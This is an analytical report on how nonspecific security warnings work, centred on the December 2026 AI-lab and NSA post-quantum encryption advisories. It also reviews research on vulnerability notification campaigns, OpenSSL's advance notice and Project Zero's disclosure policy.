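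The probability of harm before the warning is also uncertain. Herley complained in 2009 of "a real scarcity of data on the frequency and severity of attacks," and AI-enabled attacks are newer and harder to identify than the ones he had in mind. Hospitals can get a price for a replacement system but can only guess what share of future attacks it would stop. Richardson wrote that little was known about individual users' circumstances even for weather forecasts, which people have used for far longer.

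There is also no good figure for how much a vague warning helps attackers. CrowdStrike found that attackers quickly adopt public exploits, but those are working code, which is much more useful to them than a hint. How recipients will respond is also unknown. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith use a version of the cost-loss model in which the share of people who comply with warnings depends on the false alarm rate, so a developer can't choose the best rate without knowing how its audience will react.

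A recipient who lacks these numbers can still work backward from a decision. To justify replacing the system, the hospital that starts at 5% and has a threshold of 10% needs to believe that the developer would be at least 2.1 times as likely to issue this warning if the threat were real as if it weren't. A ratio of 1.4 is enough to justify the generic action. If the hospital had started at 1%, replacing the system would require a ratio of 11, which very few warnings without details could reach.

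## The encryption warnings of December 2026

Hardly anyone outside the AI labs and a few agencies had numbers like these in the first week of December 2026. That week, US officials and AI companies urged organizations to replace much of their encryption without saying what was wrong with it. Several recipients still changed their plans within days. This makes the episode a better test of nonspecific warnings than OpenAI's forecast, the Five Eyes statement or the open letter, all of which had little visible effect on budgets or rules.

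### Public-key and post-quantum cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact set up a secret connection. Each has a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The computers use these keys to agree on a shared secret and to sign data so that others can check where it came from. Working out a private key from its public key requires solving a mathematical problem that, as far as anyone knows, is too hard for ordinary computers. RSA, the oldest system in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem and get similar strength from much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but use problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The two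 main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secrets and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### Six days of announcements

On November 30, Anthropic published research in which its unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, reported that outside cryptographers noted the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed there was no practical danger, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations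 to keep to their existing timetables.

On December 2, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

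Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance that night. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and gives no reason for the hurry. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived.

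The NCSC also called for "urgent action" on December 2, but in line with its existing timelines. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the NSA had briefed the NCSC and that Whitehouse still saw no immediate threat.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, waited until late on December 3 to publish a short statement (NIST, 2026). In it, by Soghoian's account, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organizations to speed up "aggressively." NIST also promised to move up the dates for retiring older algorithms.

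On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography, and that these weaknesses had always existed. They named no algorithm, but they announced that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and their critical systems even sooner.

The order of events caused avoidable confusion. On Monday, Anthropic had slightly lowered confidence in the new algorithms, and on Wednesday the NSA told people to switch to them quickly. A reader who thought the NSA was reacting to the lattice research could reasonably have decided to wait. Matishak and Martin reported that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant that research, and NIST's statement seemed to address only the published work. The NCSC told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned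 other algorithms, and the two labs confirmed on December 5 that it had nothing to do with lattices. The NSA could have said so at the start while revealing very little, because it was already telling everyone to adopt the lattice standards.

### What the issuers hid and what they advised

*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) lists three things the agencies left out: which algorithms were affected, how much security they had lost, and what an attack would cost. The labs disclosed none of these on December 5. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

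The advice was much more detailed. Besides an inventory and a newer version of TLS, the NSA asked for new certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for a server's identity), reissued certificates, re-signed software and updated firmware. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

Officials also promoted cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. An organization with this ability doesn't need to know which algorithm will fail next, and it would be better prepared if somebody turned the lattice research into a practical attack. The NCSC published a separate post on the subject, *Cryptographic agility* (2026), and Whitehouse had already recommended agility in response to the lattice results.

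### Reading the advisory for clues

Within hours, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, tried to work out which algorithm the NSA hadn't named. The NSA's guidance told operators to look particularly for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples covered every elliptic curve in common use except P-384 and P-521 (the numbers are the curves' sizes in bits). Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." These include P-256 and the Curve25519 family, which together secure most web connections that haven't moved to post-quantum algorithms. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

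Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but was less confident in his own reading of the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. If the NSA would have used the same wording anyway, that wording shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Matthew Garrett, a security developer, found a clue that was harder to dismiss. Neither 2,048-bit RSA keys nor P-256 were on the NSA's approved lists, but the agency allowed the RSA keys where old equipment required them and made no such exception for P-256. NIST normally rates P-256 at 128 bits of security and 2,048-bit RSA at 112. Each extra bit of security doubles an attacker's work, so P-256 should be about 65,000 times as hard to break.

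Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, also noted that Chrome and Mozilla had both announced moves away from P-256. Chrome's plan distinguished between websites' own certificates and the intermediate certificates that authorities use to sign them. An attacker who breaks a website's key can impersonate only that site, but one who breaks an intermediate key can impersonate any site. Chrome planned to stop trusting intermediates that used P-256, while still accepting those that used 2,048-bit RSA.

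| Clue | Reading that points to weak 256-bit curves | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's list of algorithms to look for covers P-256 and Ed25519, a signature system from the Curve25519 family | The NSA singled them out | They were outside its approved lists before the discovery |
| The NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment, but not P-256 | P-256 is now the weaker of the two | Some old equipment may support only 2,048-bit RSA, while anything that supports P-256 may support P-384 too |
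| The NSA accepts hybrid key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a new one and which it used to advise against | The old algorithms need replacing quickly | Hurry alone doesn't identify the weak algorithm |
| Chrome will reject P-256 intermediates but accept 2,048-bit RSA ones | Google's engineers think P-256 is weaker | Google may simply be following the NSA's guidance |

Other well-informed people added to the uncertainty. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Steven Bellovin reached nearly the opposite conclusion about RSA in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He reasoned that since the NSA still accepted RSA, AI had probably made no progress on factoring. Prince may have known more, or he may have kept his advice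 broad to avoid revealing what was affected.

The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. According to Soghoian, Schneier also cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, and may apply it to an algorithm when an attack takes less work than it should, even if the attack is still impractical. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the transition as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

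Hurst was right that the inventory list proved little by itself. Chrome's plan and Schneier's source make Valsorda's conclusion more likely than not, although both could come from the same briefing or NSA text. None of this evidence shows how much an attack would cost. Garrett could say only that breaking P-256 almost certainly cost more than $5 in rented computing.

### How much the secrecy protected

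Withholding the algorithm's name was only partly effective. Valsorda published his guess on the day of the advisory, and any foreign intelligence service employs people who can read the same clues. If he was right, attackers with a strong AI model can now point it at 256-bit curves with more confidence that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that labs outside the United States were also doing research.

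No public guess described the attack's method, which was probably the most valuable part of the secret. An attacker who knows only that P-256 is weak still has to do original mathematics to exploit it.

The NSA could have hidden the name better by treating RSA and elliptic curves alike, as Prince did. But some operators can't move to post-quantum algorithms yet and need to know what to use in the meantime. The NSA told them that P-384 or RSA would do for now, which also hinted to everyone else which algorithms were weak. Any issuer that recommends old algorithms for interim use will find such hints hard to avoid.

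The partial leak was also unfair to less expert defenders. Specialists could follow Valsorda's reasoning and change their plans, but a small hospital probably had nobody who would have understood why it mattered that a list left out RSA. A short official list of algorithms to replace first would have helped that hospital and told skilled attackers little more than they could already infer.

### What an earlier start was worth

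Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the AI companies' disclosure did not change the steps, however much urgency it added. The institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argued that no agency should have needed the advisory to begin its inventory, since a presidential order and a budget office directive had already covered the work. The warning's value therefore lies almost entirely in getting people to act sooner.

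Upgrading encryption sooner protects more traffic, because an eavesdropper who records a connection today keeps the recording after both ends upgrade. An organization that switches its key exchange in January 2027 instead of January 2029 leaves the eavesdropper with two fewer years of data to decrypt. A later announcement, however detailed, could not protect traffic that had already been recorded. This is the best argument for having warned people before publishing the details.

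With signatures, by contrast, most of the protection comes at the end of the transition, when computers stop trusting the old keys. An attacker gains nothing from forging a signature that computers no longer trust, but any computer that still trusts an old key remains exposed, even if it also accepts the replacement. If a practical attack appears halfway through the transition, the organization is still open to forgery. That is a reason to start early, though an early start helps little if the organization doesn't finish.

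People about to buy equipment also gained. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms, and Otto notes that the advisory came 30 days before that date. Hurst imagined a buyer asking a vendor how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer is much better off finding out before signing the contract. The buyer can use a public advisory to justify the requirement to a purchasing department, and competing vendors receive the same message at the same time.

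Hurst also gave a good example of why officials might push hard without a new emergency. The White House budget office set a December 2009 deadline for federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a system for signing the records that connect web addresses to servers. Nearly 17 years later, NIST could still find federal domains without it.

### The costs of hurrying

Soghoian feared a repeat of the Y2K upgrades, when organizations fixed software that couldn't handle the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down. He cited a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause.

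Dalton thought much of this risk came from the word "immediate." It should mean that leaders assign money and staff and begin the inventory now, not that engineers install new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them. Several of the NSA's steps also have to happen in order, and the whole list takes months or years. For example, nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authorities that sign them.

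Supply is another limit. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers require, according to the R Street Institute. A stronger warning sends more buyers to those few vendors without speeding up certification.

Hurrying also takes people away from other security work. Valsorda wanted the transition to come before all other cryptography work, but said flaws that let attackers run their own code might still matter more. These flaws probably do matter more for most hospitals, because criminals already use them and there was no public sign of anyone using the new attack. A hospital that postponed urgent patches to hunt for P-256 would have made itself less safe.

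The wording also caused anxiety. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed* (Shao, 2026) described "alarm and consternation" among security professionals. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to move quickly.

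Bitcoin fell and security stocks rose. Bitcoin's signatures use another 256-bit curve, secp256k1, which Garrett thought was probably weak if Ed25519 was. But Garrett wasn't sure that Ed25519 was weak, so anyone who sold bitcoin on this reasoning was relying on two uncertain judgments. Holders couldn't change Bitcoin's signature system on their own, and without knowing what an attack would cost, they had no good way to decide between selling and waiting.

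### Four timetables

Recipients who wanted to know how fast to move got several answers.

| Who set the pace | For whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | National security systems | Accelerate at once; buy only quantum-resistant products from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | Finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| NIST | Users of its standards, especially federal agencies | Milestones in 2030 and 2031, and an end to older algorithms after 2035; faster dates to follow |
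| NCSC | British organizations with valuable data, critical systems or complex dependencies | Finish the most important work by January 1, 2031 |

NIST's dates come from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the 2030 date applies to key exchange and the 2031 date to signatures. Matishak and Martin report that June's executive order sets the same two dates for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. Otto's description of a single move from 2035 to 2030 therefore seems too simple.

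Some of the differences between deadlines make sense. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't much care whether someone can read their shopping history in 2101. A British retailer and an American intelligence agency could therefore sensibly choose different deadlines for the same attack.

The NCSC's choice is harder to interpret. Although the NSA had briefed it, the NCSC kept the timetable it had published in 2025 and still recommended a measured approach for most users. It may have judged the attack too expensive to threaten ordinary organizations before 2031, or it may have thought that a faster timetable would cause more outages than the attacks would. British readers couldn't tell which. A bank that believed the first explanation could relax a little, while one that believed the second should move faster if it had the staff to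 do so safely.

The labs' own deadline may be the best public clue to how serious the findings are. The labs know what they found, and they brought forward expensive work by years, which is stronger evidence than a press release. But the deadline applies only to the labs, which hold models that foreign governments want to steal and have more engineers and newer systems than a water utility.

### Who needed the missing facts

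Any organization that could already turn on hybrid key exchange but had been putting it off could act on the NSA's warning without knowing the algorithm's name. Valsorda advised using the most widely available hybrid, which combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM. An attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic, so the hybrid protects the organization even if Curve25519 turns out to be weak.

Certificate authorities did need to know which systems were weak, and they learned what to do from Chrome. Garrett calculated that Chrome's schedule effectively gave them until the end of the following week to switch their intermediate and root keys from P-256 to P-384. Otherwise, certificates they issued would still be in use when Chrome stopped trusting the P-256 keys. An authority that knew only that "some cryptographic systems" were weak might have replaced the wrong keys first or none at all.

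Chrome's decision is also the clearest case of a rule changing during the episode, but the public warning may not have caused it. Google endorsed the government's guidance on the day it appeared and may have had a private briefing. If so, the details in that briefing led to the decision, and everyone else learned from the result. NIST's promise of faster dates, made five weeks after it had published its timetable, is more likely to be an effect of the warnings. But NIST also referred to the lattice research, and it hadn't yet published the new dates.

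Even the name wasn't enough for some owners of older hardware to decide what to do. Many computers keep the key that proves their identity in a security chip called a TPM, and most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. RSA signatures are much slower, which is a problem if the chip has to sign every request. Garrett estimated that extracting a key from such a chip would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in the chip is probably still safer than a strong key on an ordinary disk, but if it costs less, the owner should move the key or replace the machine. Garrett couldn't decide without knowing the cost of breaking P-256, which nobody had published or deduced.

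The agencies could have given a rough cost for the attack without revealing the method. "Beyond the means of criminals for the next two years," if true, would have let most companies plan calmly and let the owners of older chips keep them for now. Rival governments would also have learned something about how far the attack had progressed, so the decision isn't easy. Officials had ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. As Valsorda noted, that leaves room for an attack that is possible now but so expensive that few organizations could afford it. The officials' wording may imply a high cost, but it is too vague to plan around.

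### What would show that the warning was well judged

The most useful thing to learn later would be how much the attack would have cost in December 2026. If a government could have afforded it then, the NSA was right to hurry the owners of classified systems, and the NCSC's 2031 date will look too late for British organizations with similar secrets. If the attack is still unaffordable in 2031, most companies would have lost little by following their old plans.

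It will also matter how soon someone else finds the weaknesses. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that when Claude attacked the HAWK signature scheme in July 2026, a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked it by a different mathematical route. Two labs separately found the weaknesses behind the December warnings, although they didn't say whether they had found the same ones. Rediscovery within a few months would suggest that defenders badly needed the head start the warnings gave them. But it would reflect less well on the agencies if the new discoverers said they had used the NSA's list to decide where to look.

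Companies such as Cloudflare and Google can measure how many connections use post-quantum key exchange. Adoption was already rising, so only a clear jump above the earlier trend would count in the warning's favor. Outages caused by rushed changes, or a queue of buyers waiting for certified products, would count against it.

The exact discovery dates would help outsiders judge the issuers' timing. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" after finding them "in recent months." If officials then spent months deciding what to say, eavesdroppers could have used that time to record traffic that a faster warning might have protected. Soghoian raised a worse possibility, that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years and kept them secret to use them. No public evidence supports this, but if it is true, disclosure years earlier could have let organizations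 make the same changes at a normal pace.

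## Whether recipients act more when advisories are specific

Skilled readers could work out part of what the NSA left out in December 2026, but a small hospital had only the text of the advisory. Researchers have tested whether recipients like the hospital do more when a notice tells them more. Since 2011 they have searched for machines with a known flaw and notified some of the owners, usually chosen at random, with the rest as a control group. They then check who has fixed the flaw, so the results don't depend on owners' own reports.

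### Specific notices after a public alarm

In April 2014, Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became front-page news. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt connections, and the flaw let attackers read a server's memory, including its private keys. Three weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and other researchers found about 4,600 contacts for machines that were still vulnerable. They emailed a random half on April 28 and the other half on May 7. Each email listed the recipient's own vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide.

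In the Heartbleed study, 39.5% of the half emailed first had begun patching after eight days, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. Both groups later reached about 57%. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and notes that the Heartbleed team attributed much of the high patching rate to the flaw's fame.

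Everyone in the experiment had three weeks to hear about Heartbleed before the email went out. Recipients learned from it which of their machines were still vulnerable. An administrator at a hospital who has read a dozen articles about AI-enabled attacks may likewise know about the danger but not know that one of the hospital's servers is exposed.

Far fewer owners took the second step, which was to get new keys and certificates. Experts advised this because attackers might have stolen a site's private key before the site was patched. Among popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% reused the old key and so gained no protection.

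An earlier bug in Debian, a version of Linux, had definitely compromised keys. Owners patched it more slowly than Heartbleed but replaced their certificates faster. The researchers suspected that many Heartbleed victims didn't replace their certificates because their keys had only possibly been stolen. In December 2026 the NSA also asked for new certificates without saying how likely an attack was, so some recipients may not replace theirs either.

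### How much detail helps

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, directly tested the effect of detail in notices by reporting infected websites to their owners and hosting companies. After 16 days, 62% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of those that received none. Notices with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as no notice.

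In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues found a weaker effect. They notified network operators about exposed industrial control systems, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Some operators received a short email, some a short email with a link, and some a long email with repair instructions. For the first two problems, about 56% more operators acted within two days after the long emails than after the short ones, but the gap shrank over the following days and was not statistically significant. None of the emails made a significant difference to the third problem, which operators had heard about many times before.

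Even the short emails were quite specific, because each came with a list of the recipient's vulnerable machines. Someone who knows the address of an exposed controller can take it offline without reading a long explanation, while the owner of an infected website has to find the malware. This may be why leaving out detail did more harm in Vasek and Moore's experiment.

*Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes an early 2017 experiment with more than 24,000 websites. Some had outdated WordPress software, and others had left a Git folder open to the public, which can reveal the site's source code and passwords. Most emails named the problem and offered a full report. A smaller group got something closer to a nonspecific warning, a friendly note that said only that the researchers had found a security issue and asked whom they should tell.

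Among sites with exposed Git folders, 20.4% of those that got the vague, friendly note fixed the problem within six weeks, compared with 22.5 to 25.8% of those that got the other emails and 13.0% of those that got no email. The vague note seems to have worked nearly as well as the others, and the gap may be due to chance.

However, 13% of the sites that got the vague note asked for the full report, and three-quarters of those then fixed the problem. Among those that didn't ask, only 12% fixed it, which is no better than the control group. Among sites that got one of the other emails and never opened the report, 18% fixed it. People who ask for a report are probably more motivated to fix problems anyway, so this comparison is rough. But it suggests that the vague note worked by getting some sites to ask the researchers for details. A hospital that reads a public warning from an AI developer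 usually has nobody to ask for more detail.

Making a warning more alarming is different from making it more detailed, and two studies found no consistent benefit from doing so. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) tested adding descriptions of how an attacker might exploit each flaw. The descriptions raised the repair rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for some flaws but lowered it by 8 points for another, and the samples were small. Hennig and colleagues warned some owners of hacked German websites that they could be blocked or lose their reputation, and sent other owners a neutral message. The difference in wording had no significant effect.

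Generic advice can work if recipients know that they have a problem. Turcios Rodriguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, studied 177 customers of an internet provider whose home devices were infected with Mirai-type malware. Providers usually can't tell which device is infected, so the notice listed five steps meant to cover every kind of device. In a follow-up phone survey, 92% of notified customers reported taking at least one step, but only 24% reported taking all five. Following the instructions raised the chance of a successful cleanup by 32%. Unlike readers of the August 2026 open letter, these customers knew that something in their own home was infected.

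### Reaching someone who can act

Specific details can only help recipients who read them. In Stock and colleagues' experiment, every email to 13% of the Git sites bounced. Recipients whose mail went through Google opened far fewer messages than most others, probably because of its spam filter. Among the Git sites where the researchers could confirm that somebody had opened the email, only 26% viewed the report, but 74% of those fixed the problem. In an earlier campaign, in January 2016, Stock and others sent 35,832 reports but could confirm for only 5.8% of them that they had reached a reader.

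Warnings can also get lost when they go through intermediaries. Li and colleagues sent some of their firewall findings directly to operators and others to national emergency response teams or US-CERT, the US government's team, to pass on. After two days, 9.8% of operators who had received a detailed email directly had fixed something, compared with 3.1% of those whose findings went to the national teams and 1.4% of those whose findings went to US-CERT. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded anything. An AI developer that reports a danger only to a government can't assume that the people at risk will hear about it.

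In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, 59% of those notified by letter fixed their sites, compared with 40% of those notified by email and 4.3% of the control group.

The sender's name usually matters less than how specific the notice is. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* compared notices from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organization, and found that detailed reports raised cleanup rates regardless of the sender. Hennig and colleagues compared notices from a university, two hosting companies and Germany's federal response team, and also found no significant difference between senders. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) lists one study in which the sender mattered considerably and several in which it hardly mattered.

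Warnings seem to work better when the sender has authority and the recipient faces consequences. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers told website owners about a privacy failing in their use of Google Analytics. According to Hennig and colleagues, between 34% and 76% of owners fixed it, depending on the message, sender and channel, and more of them did so when a university law group mentioned fines. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied a harsher approach, in which a provider quarantines vulnerable equipment until the owner repairs it. AI developers have a similar power over their customers, since they can suspend stolen access keys.

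| Problem | Fixed without a notice | Fixed after a notice | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on websites, 2011 | 45% | 62% with a detailed notice | 16 days |
| Heartbleed, 2014 (at least one machine patched) | 27% | 40% | 8 days |
| WordPress flaws, 2016 | 23% | 25 to 27% | About a month |
| Flaws in individual websites' scripts, 2016 | 2% | 9 to 17% | About a month |
| Exposed Git folders, 2017 | 13% | 20 to 26% | 6 weeks |
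| WordPress flaws, 2017 | 14% | 16 to 18% | 6 weeks |

Notices did little to increase repairs of WordPress, which often updates itself. Stock and colleagues suspected that the sites still vulnerable in 2017 were mostly neglected. Notices about flaws in individual sites' scripts raised the repair rate several-fold, probably because the owners had no other way to learn of the flaws.

Many machines remain exposed even when notices work relatively well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, no more than 18% of operators acted on the most successful notices, most of the extra repairs came within days, and a second round of emails had no effect. Hennig and colleagues found that 58% of the 581 sites they notified were still compromised eight weeks later. Many of the 42 owners they interviewed had overlooked the emails or dismissed them as spam. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies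 handle such notices internally, also describes repair rates as consistently low.

### CISA's targeted notices and Shields Up

CISA sends notices much like the ones in these experiments. It searches the internet for flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use and contacts the owners of affected devices (CISA, 2023). Each notice gives the device's maker and model, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to deal with it. Regional staff deliver the notices and may help with repairs, so CISA avoids some of the problems researchers had with email.

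The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* reports that government bodies, including school districts, received 641 notices and healthcare organizations received 440. Those two groups alone received 1,081 notices, so many evidently didn't lead to a fix.

It is also unclear how many of the 800 fixes CISA caused, because it had no control group and, in the experiments above, 2% to 45% of owners fixed the problem without hearing from anyone. CISA could get a better estimate while still contacting every owner. Its staff can't reach everyone on the same day, so they could contact owners in random order and compare those they have reached with those still waiting, as the Heartbleed researchers did.

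CISA's Shields Up campaign was far broader. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the agency urged every US organization to prepare for disruptive attacks, though it said it knew of no specific, credible threat to the country. It recommended generic actions such as multi-factor authentication, patching known flaws and testing backups.

There appears to be no public evaluation of whether organizations did these things because of the campaign. One would be hard to carry out, because the whole country received the advice at once and the war gave everyone a separate reason to follow it. A scan from outside also can't show whether a hospital has tested its backups. The Heartbleed results suggest it would help to follow a campaign like this by scanning for organizations that still look exposed and telling each of them what is wrong.

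### OpenSSL's week of notice

Some issuers deliberately announce a flaw before they describe it. On October 25, 2022, OpenSSL's developers said they would fix a critical flaw on November 1, between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC. According to NetSec.news, they named the affected versions, 3.0 to 3.0.6, but did not say what the flaw was.

Administrators could use the week to check whether their systems were affected. A post on the forum of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, titled *OpenSSL 3.0.7 will fix a CRITICAL security vulnerability*, said that users of version 3.0 would need to patch immediately and that users of the older version 1.1.1 were safe. Elsewhere, volunteers compiled a table of operating systems and the OpenSSL versions they came with. A team that found version 3.0 on its servers could schedule someone to work on the afternoon of November 1.

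OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains that the developers gave details of the flaw to a smaller group of organizations on October 25, and that several of them tested it during the week. They found that on some versions of Linux, an attack would only overwrite memory that was not yet in use. Many modern systems also had protections that would usually turn an attack into a crash. OpenSSL therefore lowered the rating from critical to high on the day it released the fix, though it still urged people to upgrade as soon as possible.

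OpenSSL's public warning was wrong about the severity but right about the product, the versions and the date. A team that had spent an hour listing its servers lost almost nothing, because it needed the list to install the update anyway, but a team that had canceled other work for the week lost more. Nobody seems to have measured how many teams did either, or whether the notice led to faster patching. OpenSSL couldn't count them because it doesn't track who uses its software.

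TechRadar's *OpenSSL is patching just its second critical security flaw ever* said that an early announcement could prompt criminals to look for the flaw, but that industry experts thought the benefits sometimes outweighed this risk. By saying that version 1.1.1 was safe, OpenSSL also hinted, correctly, that the flaw was in code new to version 3.0. When the fix came out a week later, OpenSSL had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A longer wait would have been riskier because attackers would have had more time to find it.

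The private testing also suggests that AI developers could make their warnings more accurate by sharing dangerous findings with several independent experts before announcing them. The experts may find that a developer has overstated the danger. OpenSSL's developers couldn't know how every system arranged its memory, and outside organizations corrected their estimate within a week.

### Project Zero's early notices

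Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began giving earlier notice in July 2025. It now announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the product, the recipient of the report, the date of the report and the deadline for a fix, normally 90 days later (Willis, 2025). It withholds technical details until the deadline or, if a fix arrives in time, for up to 30 days after the fix.

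The notices are mainly for companies that build other people's components into their products. When the maker of a graphics chip fixes a flaw in its driver, phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the new driver in an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap." A phone maker that sees a notice about its chip can ask the supplier when the fix will be ready and plan to include it in an upcoming update.

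Willis conceded that the policy might create "unwelcome noise" for makers that deliver their own updates, since nobody else can act on the news. He argued that these were now a minority of cases and that one simple policy for everyone was worth the inconvenience. He also denied that the notices would help attackers.

Commenters on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raised other objections. Ian McKellar wrote that Google was not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products, though he noted that half the flaws then subject to the policy were in Google's own products. Another commenter thought 90 days might be too long now that AI can work out from a patch what flaw it fixes and find similar flaws elsewhere.

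The public record gives some support to Willis on fairness. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's Android or Pixel products. The record is less reassuring about attackers, because the same page listed about 30 reports awaiting fixes in Apple software, mostly in code that handles images. An attacker could learn roughly where to look from that list, though far less than from a description of any one flaw.

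There is no good evidence yet that the policy shortens the gap. Project Zero still called it a trial in November 2026 and doesn't appear to have published an evaluation. Its tracker has a column for the first known date on which a fix protected a user's device, but Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists that date as unknown for about half of the fixed flaws. For flaws reported in 2026, the share was about four in five. Most of the known dates are for Microsoft and Oracle, which deliver their own updates, so the data is missing mainly where the policy was meant to help. For one Samsung flaw, the fix was ready on October 7, 2025, and the first phone known to have it was protected by October 28, but nobody can say whether that would have taken longer without the notice.

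| Notice | Named | Left out | First step for a recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, October 2022 | Product, versions, severity, time of the fix | Nature of the flaw | Find affected servers and arrange staff |
| Project Zero, since July 2025 | Maker or project, product, deadline | Nature and severity of the flaw | Ask the supplier about the fix |
| Shields Up, February 2022 | Generic precautions | Specific attacker, target and date | Check basic defenses |
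| NSA, December 2026 | Steps for moving to new encryption | Weak algorithm and cost of an attack | Start an inventory |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | A level of hacking ability | Software at risk, victims, date | Very little that was new |

OpenSSL and Project Zero withheld the details an attacker would need most but still told recipients whether the notice concerned them. Recipients can't learn that from a forecast like OpenAI's.

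### Applying the results to AI warnings

The experiments are most relevant when a developer knows who is at risk. If Anthropic finds that attackers have stolen a customer's access key, it can tell that customer which key to replace. Critics of its GTG-1002 report wanted this sort of detail. Anthropic could test its own notices by varying the amount of detail at random and checking how soon customers replace their keys. It should probably suspend any key that attackers are already using, regardless of what it tells the customer.

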